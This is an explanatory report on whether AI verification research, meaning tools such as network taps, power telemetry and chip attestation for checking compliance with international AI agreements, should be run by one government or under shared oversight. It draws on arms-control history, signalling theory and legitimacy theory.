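# National control or shared oversight of AI verification research

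## What AI verification research is and who can control it

AI verification means using technical tools, inspection or intelligence gathering to check that a state or company is keeping a stated rule on how it develops or uses artificial intelligence. Verification research is the earlier work of designing, building and testing the tools. The field dates from about 2020 and was still very small in July 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers of the most capable AI systems published a statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. The signatories wanted the option to exist later but were not calling for a pause, as Stan (2026)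 noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

The one-sentence request does not specify a leader, a funder or partner countries. A government can support an effort by running it or by paying someone else to run it, and "international" could mean a group of American allies or a project that includes China. The signatories have not settled these questions. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like the companies to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he does not know what form the tools should take, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026).

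Later proposals differ on who should take charge. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, wants a US agency to lead together with industry. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), treats pacing as a matter for talks between Washington and Beijing. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, a Sheffield engineering firm that builds verification tools, thinks Britain should take the lead (*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, 2026). The choice matters because most of these tools work only if the inspected country lets them in and the inspecting country trusts the results. Either country might object to a device that its rival designed alone.

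### Checking one rule

Suppose two governments agree that a particular data centre will run only inference, not training. Training is the long computation that produces a model or makes an existing one more capable, and inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) lists this rule among the claims worth verifying. The rule would let a country keep using its existing AI while promising not to build more capable AI in that data centre. The country that owns the data centre is the host, and the country that checks it is the inspector. Under a reciprocal agreement, each country is both host and inspector.

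Within a single country, verification is mostly a job for auditors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, to safety work and to serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today. A foreign inspector can't make that threat, and the host will not show a rival its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), its customers' data or any military work. The inspector therefore has to learn one fact about the building and as little else as possible.

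*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. For the example rule, the inspector would need more than one tool to check that the host is really running the inference it reports, that nothing else is running alongside it, and that the host isn't doing the training in a hidden data centre instead.

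Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, can be used to check reported work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which taps on every link between the data centre and the outside world compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host has to keep the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes, the host sends the matching data to a secure facility, and a separate cluster there repeats the computation to check whether the declared model produces those outputs from those inputs. If the host has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random challenges will expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200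 challenges give a 96% chance, however much traffic there was. Taps in this position are also meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building unnoticed, though they do not directly prevent the run.

Power telemetry is less intrusive for the host, since a meter on the supply cable handles no data. In large training runs the chips compute in step and then exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference has no such cycle because requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the cycle as it drifts. It caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator who wildly varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations,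 but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way also took 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model. All the power traces were simulated, though, and any other load with a similar cycle would also set off the detector.

A chip can also produce a signed report on the code it is running, a process called attestation. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has security features of this kind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these features are better suited to limited tasks on one chip than to attesting a whole frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips.

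Human inspectors can walk through the building, compare the cabling with the plans and interview the staff. Baker and colleagues rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, with ample precedent, but how well they work depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal those insiders are.

Meters in declared data centres cannot find a hidden one, so governments fall back on national technical means, a state's own methods of watching others without their help, such as satellites and intercepted communications. These can show where a rival is putting up large buildings and power lines. They are poor at showing what the chips inside compute, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They are also the only verification tools that a government can develop in secret and use without another state's permission,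 so the question of who runs the research hardly arises for the two rivals. It does arise for third countries, which Baker and colleagues expect to have trouble checking what another state's intelligence services report.

### What the two sides need from a tool

The inspector worries that the network tap skips some of the traffic or that the host has tampered with it. The host worries that the tap secretly sends out model weights along with the hashes. Inspectors and hosts in nuclear arms control had the same worries about instruments for measuring warheads, and their terms are now used in AI verification. Authentication assures the inspector that a tool measures what it is supposed to measure and that nobody has altered it. Certification assures the host that the tool is safe to admit and leaks no secrets. Both usages follow Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001), in *Authentication Procedures*,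 a paper by specialists from the US nuclear weapons laboratories. They warn that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses "authentication" to mean checking that data are valid, so the word can cause confusion between the two communities.

The host of an arms-control inspection wants total confidence that the measurement device leaks nothing, while the inspector accepts what specialists call "appropriate" confidence in the reading. Providing either assurance alone is fairly easy, but providing both is hard, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), because each side typically wants to be the last to handle the device before it goes into use. Either side can refuse a design, so a tool that satisfies only one of them goes unused.

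Control of the research could matter years before there is any agreement to verify, because early design choices affect how easily a device can be checked. Kouzes and colleagues consider the initial design the most important stage for authentication, since choices of hardware and software can make every later check straightforward or very difficult. They give the example of a team that prefers an older processor to a faster one because the older chip has fewer features to examine. Cankaya and colleagues made a similar choice for AI. Their device contains no processor that both sides have to trust, and it splits the light in the optical fibre so that the host can watch every bit sent to the inspector. A government that joins only after the design is finished can examine such choices, but it may have to ask for a new device if it dislikes them.

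### Five arrangements

MacArthur and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inspection equipment: equipment that the inspector develops and the host then certifies, as in most IAEA inspections; equipment that the host develops and the inspector then authenticates; and equipment that the two develop together. These categories cover who builds a single instrument, but a research programme also has a budget, a list of aims, staff, test sites and a policy on publishing. Under national control, one government decides all of these. Under shared oversight, two or more governments have agreed rights to see, test, steer or jointly run the work. Possible arrangements range roughly from the most national to the most shared.

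| Arrangement | Who decides | What other governments get |
|---|---|---|
| Closed national programme | One government | Nothing, until it offers them a finished tool |
| National programme that publishes | One government | Designs and findings, for as long as it chooses to release them |
| National lead with foreign partners | One government, after hearing its partners | A part in the work, on terms the leader sets or negotiates |
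| Joint programme of rivals | The rival governments, by agreement | For the rivals, rights to design and test; for everyone else, whatever the rivals release |
| Programme of an international body | Member states, under the body's rules | Rights that come with membership, including for states with no laboratory of their own |

Publishing research does not amount to shared oversight. A foreign engineer can find a flaw in a published design but cannot make the programme fix it, and the government in charge can stop publishing whenever a result is embarrassing. Foreign partners share oversight only to the extent that a written agreement entitles them to do specific work, such as testing a tap. If the United States invites British engineers to test one but can withdraw the invitation at will, the programme is still under national control.

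The order of the table is also not a ranking by trust. A programme run only by the United States and China would exclude nearly every other government, but it would include the two whose suspicion of each other is the main obstacle. An international body offers more multilateral legitimacy, meaning that governments accept it as rightful even if they did not design it. But it might satisfy China less than a bilateral programme would if China had little say in running it.

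### Sharing one part and keeping another

A real programme may not fit one row of the table, because different parties can control its money, design, test results and access. Under the Institute for Progress's plan, for instance, philanthropists could pay for prizes that a US agency directs. Lucid Computing, a start-up, keeps control of the design and operates a testbed for verification tools on its own instrumented racks. But according to Amodo, a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the tools, has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

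Governments could divide things in the same way. Harack and colleagues recommend open infrastructure with secret tests. Anyone may examine the infrastructure, but each state keeps secret some of the tests it will run on the other's models, so that nobody can prepare a model to pass them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, includes two more options. One is multilateral auditing of hardware and software to build confidence that they have no secret back doors. This would give other governments access to a tool whose development they had neither funded nor directed. The other is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

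Test results are probably the hardest of the four to share. Milton argues that early development can and should happen in public, but that red-teaming needs people with a state's experience of cyber attack and defence. A government that has its best attackers test a tap learns the tap's weaknesses, and it would also rather not reveal some of its methods of attack. If it publishes the design but not the weaknesses, a rival has good reason to suspect that it knows how to compromise the tap. Sharing the design would then build less trust than it seems to, and a foreign government would want the right to run its own attacks.

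### The size of the field

Few people do this work, though estimates vary. Milton counts about 15 full-time engineers worldwide and fewer than a dozen projects. He puts total spending to date below £15 million, perhaps as low as £5–10 million, and includes only technical research aimed at international coordination. The Institute for Progress says that "barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification worldwide, by what it calls optimistic measures, and does not limit the figure to engineers or full-time staff. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*. The workshop had a broader subject, covering any way for outsiders to get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. It also ran alongside a large computer security conference, so many attendees may spend most of the year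 on other work.

The figures differ by a factor of about seven, and most of the difference could come from what each one counts. Milton's figure also needs some caution because his firm sells this work, and a smaller field strengthens his case that a modest British programme would lead it. He says openly that he is "talking our own book". The Institute for Progress is also arguing for more public money, and its number is three times as high as his. Both put the field in the tens of people, which is precise enough for most purposes.

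According to the Institute for Progress, a single rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Everything spent on the field so far might not pay for one such cluster. Milton thinks a £10 million grant would immediately put Britain at the front. If his estimate of total spending is even roughly right, that grant would equal at least two-thirds of all the money the field has ever had. The first government to make such a grant will have a large say in which tools exist for other governments to accept or refuse.

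## Theory: why the builder of a tool affects trust and legitimacy

### A clean report from a suspect tool

Suppose an inspector puts the chance that a host is cheating at 20%. The host allows in a monitoring tool that, if it works properly, catches 90% of cheating and never raises a false alarm. If the tool reports compliance, the inspector should lower that estimate, but how far depends on who built the tool, because a host that built it could have made it report compliance even when the host is cheating.

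It helps to imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The host is cheating in 200 of them, and a sound tool misses 20 of the 200. The 800 honest hosts all get clean reports too, so 20 of the 820 clean reports are wrong, and the chance of cheating after a clean report is 2.4%. Now suppose the inspector sees a 30% chance that the host rigged the tool. Sixty of the 200 cheats then have a rigged tool, which clears them all, and sound tools miss 14 of the other 140. That makes 74 cheats among 874 clean reports, or 8.5%. If the chance of rigging is 50%, there are 110 cheats among 910 clean reports, or 12.1%. With *b* for the chance that the host rigged the tool, the chance of cheating after a clean report is

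0.2(0.1 + 0.9*b*) / [0.2(0.1 + 0.9*b*) + 0.8].

When *b* reaches 1, the report carries no information and the inspector is back at 20%.

A better sensor barely helps once the inspector has doubts about the builder:

| Chance that the host rigged the tool | Chance of cheating after a clean report, if a sound tool catches 90% | The same, if a sound tool catches everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0% |
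| 30% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

Running the same tool repeatedly can't bring the figure below the value in the right-hand column, because a rigged tool clears the host every time. Halving the suspicion that the tool is rigged, from 30% to 15%, would lower the figure to 5.5%, a larger reduction than a perfect sensor achieves.

The calculation also favors the host because it assumes that honest hosts rig their tools as often as cheats do. An honest host has no need to, since it gets a clean report anyway. The only rigging rate that affects the answer is the rate among cheats. If only cheats rig their tools, an overall chance of rigging of just 10% means that half of the 200 cheats have done so, and the answer is again 12.1%.

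### When the inspector is the builder

If the inspector builds the tool, the inspector can stop worrying that it was rigged to hide violations. But the host then has reason to suspect that the tool might send out secrets or report a violation that never happened.

A false accusation matters most if it convinces third governments, which have to decide whether to support sanctions. In the example, an alarm from a sound tool is proof of cheating. Suppose those governments see a 10% chance that the inspector built the tool to raise an alarm whether or not the host is cheating. Out of 1,000 cases, the 900 sound tools catch 162 cheats, while the 100 rigged tools raise alarms against 20 cheats and 80 honest hosts. The alarm is then right in 182 cases out of 262, or 69%. If the governments see a 30% chance of rigging, it is right only 44% of the time. An inspector that builds its own tools may therefore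 fail to convince other governments even when it catches a real cheat.

A leak harms the host whether or not it is complying. If an agreement would benefit the host by *V* and a leak would harm it by *L*, then, other risks aside, the host should refuse the tool when the chance of a leak exceeds *V*/*L*. For example, if the harm would be twenty times the benefit, even an honest host should refuse if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 5%.

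Under a reciprocal agreement each government is both host and inspector, so handing the work to the other government only shifts suspicion from one side to the other. Building the tool together could reduce both kinds of suspicion at once. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) makes this case for AI verification, arguing that cooperation could raise mutual trust in the tools and so make governments more likely to use them. It also argues that cooperation should extend as far down as possible through the hardware, software and procedures on which a tool depends. Joint work would not bring *b* to zero, because an engineer can miss a flaw that a rival has hidden well. The overlapping layers of checks that Baker and colleagues propose are one technical remedy, though they protect best against a rigged tool when no single party built every layer.

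### Opening research as a signal

So far the inspector's initial 20% has stayed fixed. A government that opens its research might also change that number by showing that it has no plans to cheat. Talk alone won't do this, because a government that planned to cheat would say the same things. Political scientists look instead for costly signals, which are steps whose drawbacks would deter a dishonest government but not an honest one.

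The standard account is Andrew Kydd's. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the argument around a game in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested that game on people in a laboratory.

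In their version, two governments each choose to cooperate or defect. A benign government gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, 0 if both defect, and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. A hostile government has the same payoffs with the 2 and the 1 swapped, so it would rather exploit a partner than cooperate with one. Neither government knows which kind the other is. In this account, trust is the probability that a government assigns to the other being benign.

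These payoffs give a rough way to judge whether 12.1% is much worse than 2.4%. In a single round, a benign government should cooperate if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 50%, so every figure in the worked example is low enough. If the loss from being cheated is 10 instead of 1, the limit falls to 9.1%. A clean report would then just suffice if the tool had a 30% chance of being rigged, but not if it had a 50% chance.

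*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build artificial superintelligence, relies on the opposite adjustment. It treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race but each will race if it expects the other to. Because an uncontrolled race would be so dangerous, mutual restraint is far better for both sides than mutual racing, and even quite imperfect verification could support restraint. In the example, raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 raises the tolerable chance of cheating from 9.1% to 29%. But the loss from being cheated may rise as well. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a large enough lead in AI might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, and the leader would then have no incentive to accept monitoring. How much governments need to trust the builder therefore depends partly on whether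 they fear the race more than they fear their rival.

Kydd's game has two rounds, and the first is worth a fraction of the second. Hostile governments also cooperate in the first round if it is worth very little, so that they can exploit their partner later when more is at stake. If it is worth too much, even benign governments are afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes there is always a range in which only benign governments cooperate, so cooperating shows that a government is benign. With the payoffs above and initial trust of 20%, the first round has to be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second. At 10% trust the range is 20% to 25%. In theory, very suspicious governments can therefore still reassure each other, but they have to start with a smaller first round and get its size almost exactly right.

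Yoder and Haynes found that intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd expected, but the effects were much smaller than predicted. Benign players often failed to cooperate even under the best conditions, and low initial trust was a serious obstacle. The subjects were not governments with intelligence services, so the size of the shortfall may be different between states. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that one well-chosen gesture would establish trust between Washington and Beijing.

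Opening a research programme is a credible signal only if it would do more harm to a government that meant to cheat than to one that didn't. Spending money is a weak signal by this test. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts large investments in AI testbeds as sunk costs, a recognised kind of costly signal, but a government planning to cheat could pay for a testbed as easily as an honest one and would get useful research for its money. Publishing designs is a slightly stronger signal, because outsiders might notice a flaw. Giving a rival's engineers a standing right to take the tools apart and attack them is stronger again, since a government that had planted a flaw would risk exposure each time they looked. The signal loses most of its value if the government can withdraw that right as soon as the engineers get close to finding something.

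Low-cost signals may still improve credibility. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on four kinds of signal. All of them could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. A government pays reducible costs up front and can recover them later, depending on what it does. The cost of refitting data centres to take jointly designed network taps might be an example, if the host could recoup it only by keeping to an agreement.

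Even an expensive signal can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two difficulties. The gains from breaking a promise could become so large that consequences which look heavy today no longer deter anyone, and intentions change as officials leave office or as power changes those who hold it. A research programme that a government opens in 2027 is some evidence of its intentions that year, but much weaker evidence of its successor's intentions in 2032. Foreign engineers who learned how the tool works will still know after an election, as long as nobody has swapped the hardware or altered the code, so openness probably does more for *b* than for the 20%.

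### When monitoring reveals too much

Openness has a price for honest governments as well. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this price explains most of the failure to limit arms. In their model one state may secretly arm while another watches. The first state has no reason to cheat as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here *k* is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in one period, and *G* is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. τ is the probability that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which a cheat stands to lose, and δ is the weight states give to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. As in the worked example, monitoring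 can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm.

The inequality sets a minimum for τ, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. τ also has a maximum, the security requirement, because inspectors who see inside a military base may learn how to attack it. Beyond a certain point, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If monitoring gave away nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

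Suspicion of the builder can close this gap from either end. An inspector who sees a 30% chance that the host rigged the tool has to treat a detection rate of 90% as if it were 63%, and will ask for more access to make up the difference. A host who thinks the inspector's tool may leak will allow less. (The fit with the model isn't exact, because Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know how good the monitoring is.)

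Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three periods. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to do without them. The most successful agreement of the time covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the settings were, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Governments also had other reasons to refuse, such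 as opposition at home. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have this power only because the monitoring that would satisfy them is usually too dangerous to accept.

The trade-off is worst where the thing to be checked sits next to other secrets, as it can in a large data centre. Daley notes that a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that more effective monitoring can also mean more effective espionage, so better instruments don't necessarily help. AI adds to the problem because a rival can store even dull compliance data and analyse them later with stronger systems. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads the host to restrict the data, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement cite the doubt to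 demand more intrusive checks.

Shared research could slow this circle down. If engineers from both sides work out what a tool detects and what it gives away, opponents will find it harder to assume the worst about either. Daley wants this joint testing to begin before negotiating positions harden, with a panel both sides trust for the sensitive parts. Unlike inspection, research can take place on a test rack with no military work or commercial model on it, so the secrets that make a real data centre dangerous to open need not be present.

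However, engineers bring some secrets with them to a joint project. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that building verification into hardware could require deep knowledge of existing chips, which a government may not want a rival to have. Through joint testing, a potential cheat also learns exactly what the tool misses. On balance, sharing probably eases the trade-off for equipment outside the computers, such as power meters and taps on cables, but may worsen it for mechanisms inside the chip.

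### Confidence-building measures

Besides producing tools, joint tests serve as what diplomats would call confidence-building measures, modest steps that rivals take before they are ready to accept limits. During the Cold War these included hotlines, advance notice of military exercises and invitations to watch them. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998) describes two aims of such measures. The immediate aim was to show each alliance that the other was not preparing an attack, so that nobody would go to war by mistake. The longer-term aim was to build a habit of trust through cooperation on small matters. According to *Costly Signals*, a GCSP paper on Russia and Ukraine, the mechanism is reciprocity, the reverse of escalation. One side takes a step on the understanding that the other will respond.

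Whether the measures built trust is much less certain. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, credits them with an essential role in improving East-West relations. But Fisher writes that nobody has clearly established a causal link, and she leaves open whether the measures changed perceptions, helped along a change already happening, or were largely irrelevant.

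Sceptics hold that such measures work only where relations are already improving, and the timing in Europe gives them some support. The first multilateral package, in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, came after West Germany's treaties with Poland and the Soviet Union and the 1971 agreement on Berlin had calmed the most dangerous disputes. The far-reaching Vienna agreement of 1990 came after Mikhail Gorbachev had transformed Soviet policy. Students of negotiation call a conflict "ripe" when conditions favour an agreement. According to the American diplomat Richard Haass, whom Fisher cites, this requires that both sides prefer an accord to none, their leaders can agree to one, the compromise is acceptable at home, and there is a process both accept.

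Other episodes don't fit the sceptical view well. The Washington–Moscow hotline came out of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were very bad. In late 1983 the talks on intermediate-range and strategic nuclear weapons collapsed, but the Stockholm talks on confidence-building went ahead and produced an accord in 1986. India and Pakistan have adopted modest measures without accepting each other's territorial claims. A War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of cases also finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. These cases are still consistent with a weaker version of the sceptics' claim, that fear of an accident can get rivals to take a first small step, but more ambitious steps have tended to come only after political relations had improved.

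If the purpose of a joint AI verification test is to improve relations between the United States and China, the sceptics have a serious objection, and the time required is also a problem. In Europe, two decades of small tests of trust preceded the first negotiated measures, and refining those measures took another two decades. But a joint test can also produce a working tool, which a hotline call or an invitation to watch tanks does not. If relations later improve for unrelated reasons, governments that did the work in advance would have a tool ready to install. The sceptics' argument does little to weaken this reason for starting early.

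### Legitimacy and who gets a say

Other governments may reject a verification tool because they had no part in making it, even if it is accurate, leaks nothing and satisfies both rivals. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A verification programme needs sociological legitimacy among other governments, but arguments about the right to rule can affect whether it gets it.

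Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy that governments with different ideas of justice could share. They propose three substantive criteria. *Minimal moral acceptability* means the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. *Comparative benefit* means it provides something valuable that no feasible alternative would provide much better. *Institutional integrity* means its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals. They also expect an institution to have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, and to give outsiders the information they need to judge it. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the terms of its accountability, including who can hold it to account.

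Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies that issue rules, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. A research programme issues none, but its choices affect which rules anyone can later enforce. If the United States pays only for tools that detect large training runs, a future agreement to limit inference may have no tools to rely on. Their demand for information applies directly to a research programme. They compare an outsider who can't get information to someone buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The buyer assumes something is wrong with the car. In the worked example, a government that refuses outside tests gives everyone else a reason to raise *b*.

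By their standard, a body that verifies AI agreements could be legitimate yet useless to the United States and China. They reject the idea that every state must consent, because that would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions. Since China is not a democracy, a verification body could meet their consent condition without China's agreement, but it could hardly verify a deal between the two rivals.

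Legitimacy can come from participation, when those affected have a say in the decision, or from results, when the arrangement does something worthwhile. Buchanan and Keohane's criteria draw on both. In discussing participation, *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) stresses how the authority to make international norms is distributed, rather than how much time and energy each party contributes. By that measure, foreign engineers who attend every workshop but have no vote do not count as participants. Equal votes are not obviously fair either. Lefkowitz reads the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory as implying that law is illegitimate if states with unequal stakes have equal votes in making it. A country with hundreds of large data centres has more to lose from a network tap that leaks data than a country with none, though both might suffer if an AI race without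 verification ended badly.

The case for letting a small group move quickly is that a few governments could build working tools while a larger body was still negotiating its membership. Other states might accept the tools later because nothing else worked. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may fail one or two of their substantive criteria and still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the outcome without it would be grim enough, and it has the means and the political will to correct its faults. They also think that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them from within. If automated AI research is as dangerous as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* believe, and if getting wide consent takes as long as its critics expect, verification research might qualify for the exception.

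Excluded states can reasonably reply that acceptance is weak evidence of legitimacy when a state has no other choice. Buchanan and Keohane themselves call a weak democracy's participation in the World Trade Organization "hardly voluntary", since staying out would do it so much harm. A government that adopts a foreign verification tool to keep access to advanced chips would be in a similar position. It might comply while the pressure lasted, then look for a way out.

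Making the founders accountable to someone does not help much either. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A programme run by three or four rich countries could have excellent auditors and still neglect a fifth country's concerns, such as protecting its companies' secrets from the founders. By the time that country joined, the founders might have settled both the definition of a violation and the hardware, and they would have little reason to pay to replace devices that other states had already installed.

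One proposal tries to avoid this by letting the rules change after the hardware is finished. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes AI chips with a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations. Everyone could examine the design, and changing the rules would require approval from a quorum of authorised parties. Latecomers would have a say over the rules if they became authorised parties. Whoever builds the first version will probably still decide who is authorised and how large the quorum is.

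The strength of the excluded states' case for a part in the design depends on what the founders ask of them. A government with no large data centres would only have to believe the findings, and published designs with independent tests might be enough for that. A government that must let the device into its own buildings takes on all the host's risks and has a far stronger case. The founders would most likely promise these states a share of control later, but Patell and Guest's problem applies to that promise, because the leading government may be much stronger by then and have less reason to keep its word. It could make the promise more believable by publishing the designs from the start and by writing testing rights and an admission date into its agreement with its first partners, who could then object if it backed out.

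## Technical analysis: can one country's tools satisfy another

Even with published designs and a right to test them, a foreign government's engineers may not be able to tell whether a tool is sound. Letting them test it also carries risks for the country that runs the research. How serious these problems are depends heavily on the kind of tool.

### The risks of working with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, lists four risks of joint safety research. The research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help the rival catch up, which matters most to the country in the lead. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology. It could also give the rival's staff a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way around a system's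 controls.

Verification research seems fairly unlikely to advance AI capabilities, because it mostly confirms claims that someone has already made. For example, a method for checking how much computing a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. One exception is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. It might uncover properties of a model that its developers didn't know about, and a rival could learn from them.

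Leaked secrets and sabotage are more serious risks. Engineers who plan inspections of a data centre may learn how its owner protects it. A government that helps build a tool could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest managing this risk by developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws.

They consider two other kinds of joint work harder. A country could use shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, to train a dangerous model as well as to run safety experiments. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, often depend on techniques that draw out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.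 Testing a model's skill at cyber attacks may also require each side to reveal what it knows about such attacks.

This ranking is based on expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues reason from examples, put no numbers on the risks and leave the benefits of each area for later work. At least four of them also worked on Harack and colleagues' report, which calls for more investment in verification. The category is also broad, covering both power meters and mechanisms inside chips, and the chip mechanisms are riskier to share.

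### Ways to check a tool made elsewhere

Engineers have several ways to make a tool's origin matter less. Most can reassure either the inspector (authentication) or the host (certification), depending on who does the checking.

If a tool's design is published, the inspector can look for violations that the tool would miss, and the host can look for leaks. Small designs are much easier to check than large ones. Baker and colleagues report that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code and that its users have found over 1,000 security flaws in recent years. A hypervisor, the software that keeps programs on a shared machine apart, can have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert they interviewed thought a hypervisor that small would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

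How much publication helps depends on how good the reviewers are. In the earlier worked example, an inspector who saw a 30% chance that the host had rigged the tool was left with an 8.5% chance of cheating after a clean report. Suppose the inspector's engineers now review the design and find nothing:

| Chance that the review would catch a planted flaw | Remaining chance that the tool is rigged | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
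|---|---|---|
| No review | 30% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 28% | 8.1% |
| Two in three | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 3.3% |

A government with few hardware specialists might be in the second row and gain almost nothing from publication. The table also assumes that the installed device matches the published design, which a government cannot confirm by reading the design.

**Mathematical proofs** can rule out whole classes of error that someone reading the code might miss. Engineers write down exactly what the code must do and then prove that it always does it. seL4, an operating system published in 2009, was the first industrial-strength, general-purpose system with such a proof. For a network tap, one proof might show the host that the software sends out only hashes, and another might show the inspector that it hashes every packet.

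Either proof could still rest on a specification that omits something important. It also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, which is in doubt when a rival makes the processor. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described such proofs as labour-intensive and thought that AI could reduce the labour, but the proofs would still depend on the same assumption about the processor.

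**Random selection** tests whether the devices match the design. The two sides make a batch, draw some devices by lot and take them apart. If 100 of 1,000 devices are bad and the examiners always recognise a difference, opening 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one bad device. If only one of the 1,000 is bad, the chance is 3%. The method is therefore good at detecting widespread tampering but would probably miss a single altered device, even if it were installed in the building that matters most. It also can't reveal a flaw in the design, because devices with the flaw would still match it.

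Opening a computer chip is much harder than opening a meter. Specialists remove the chip's layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope and compare the result with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues consider this one of the more ambitious options.

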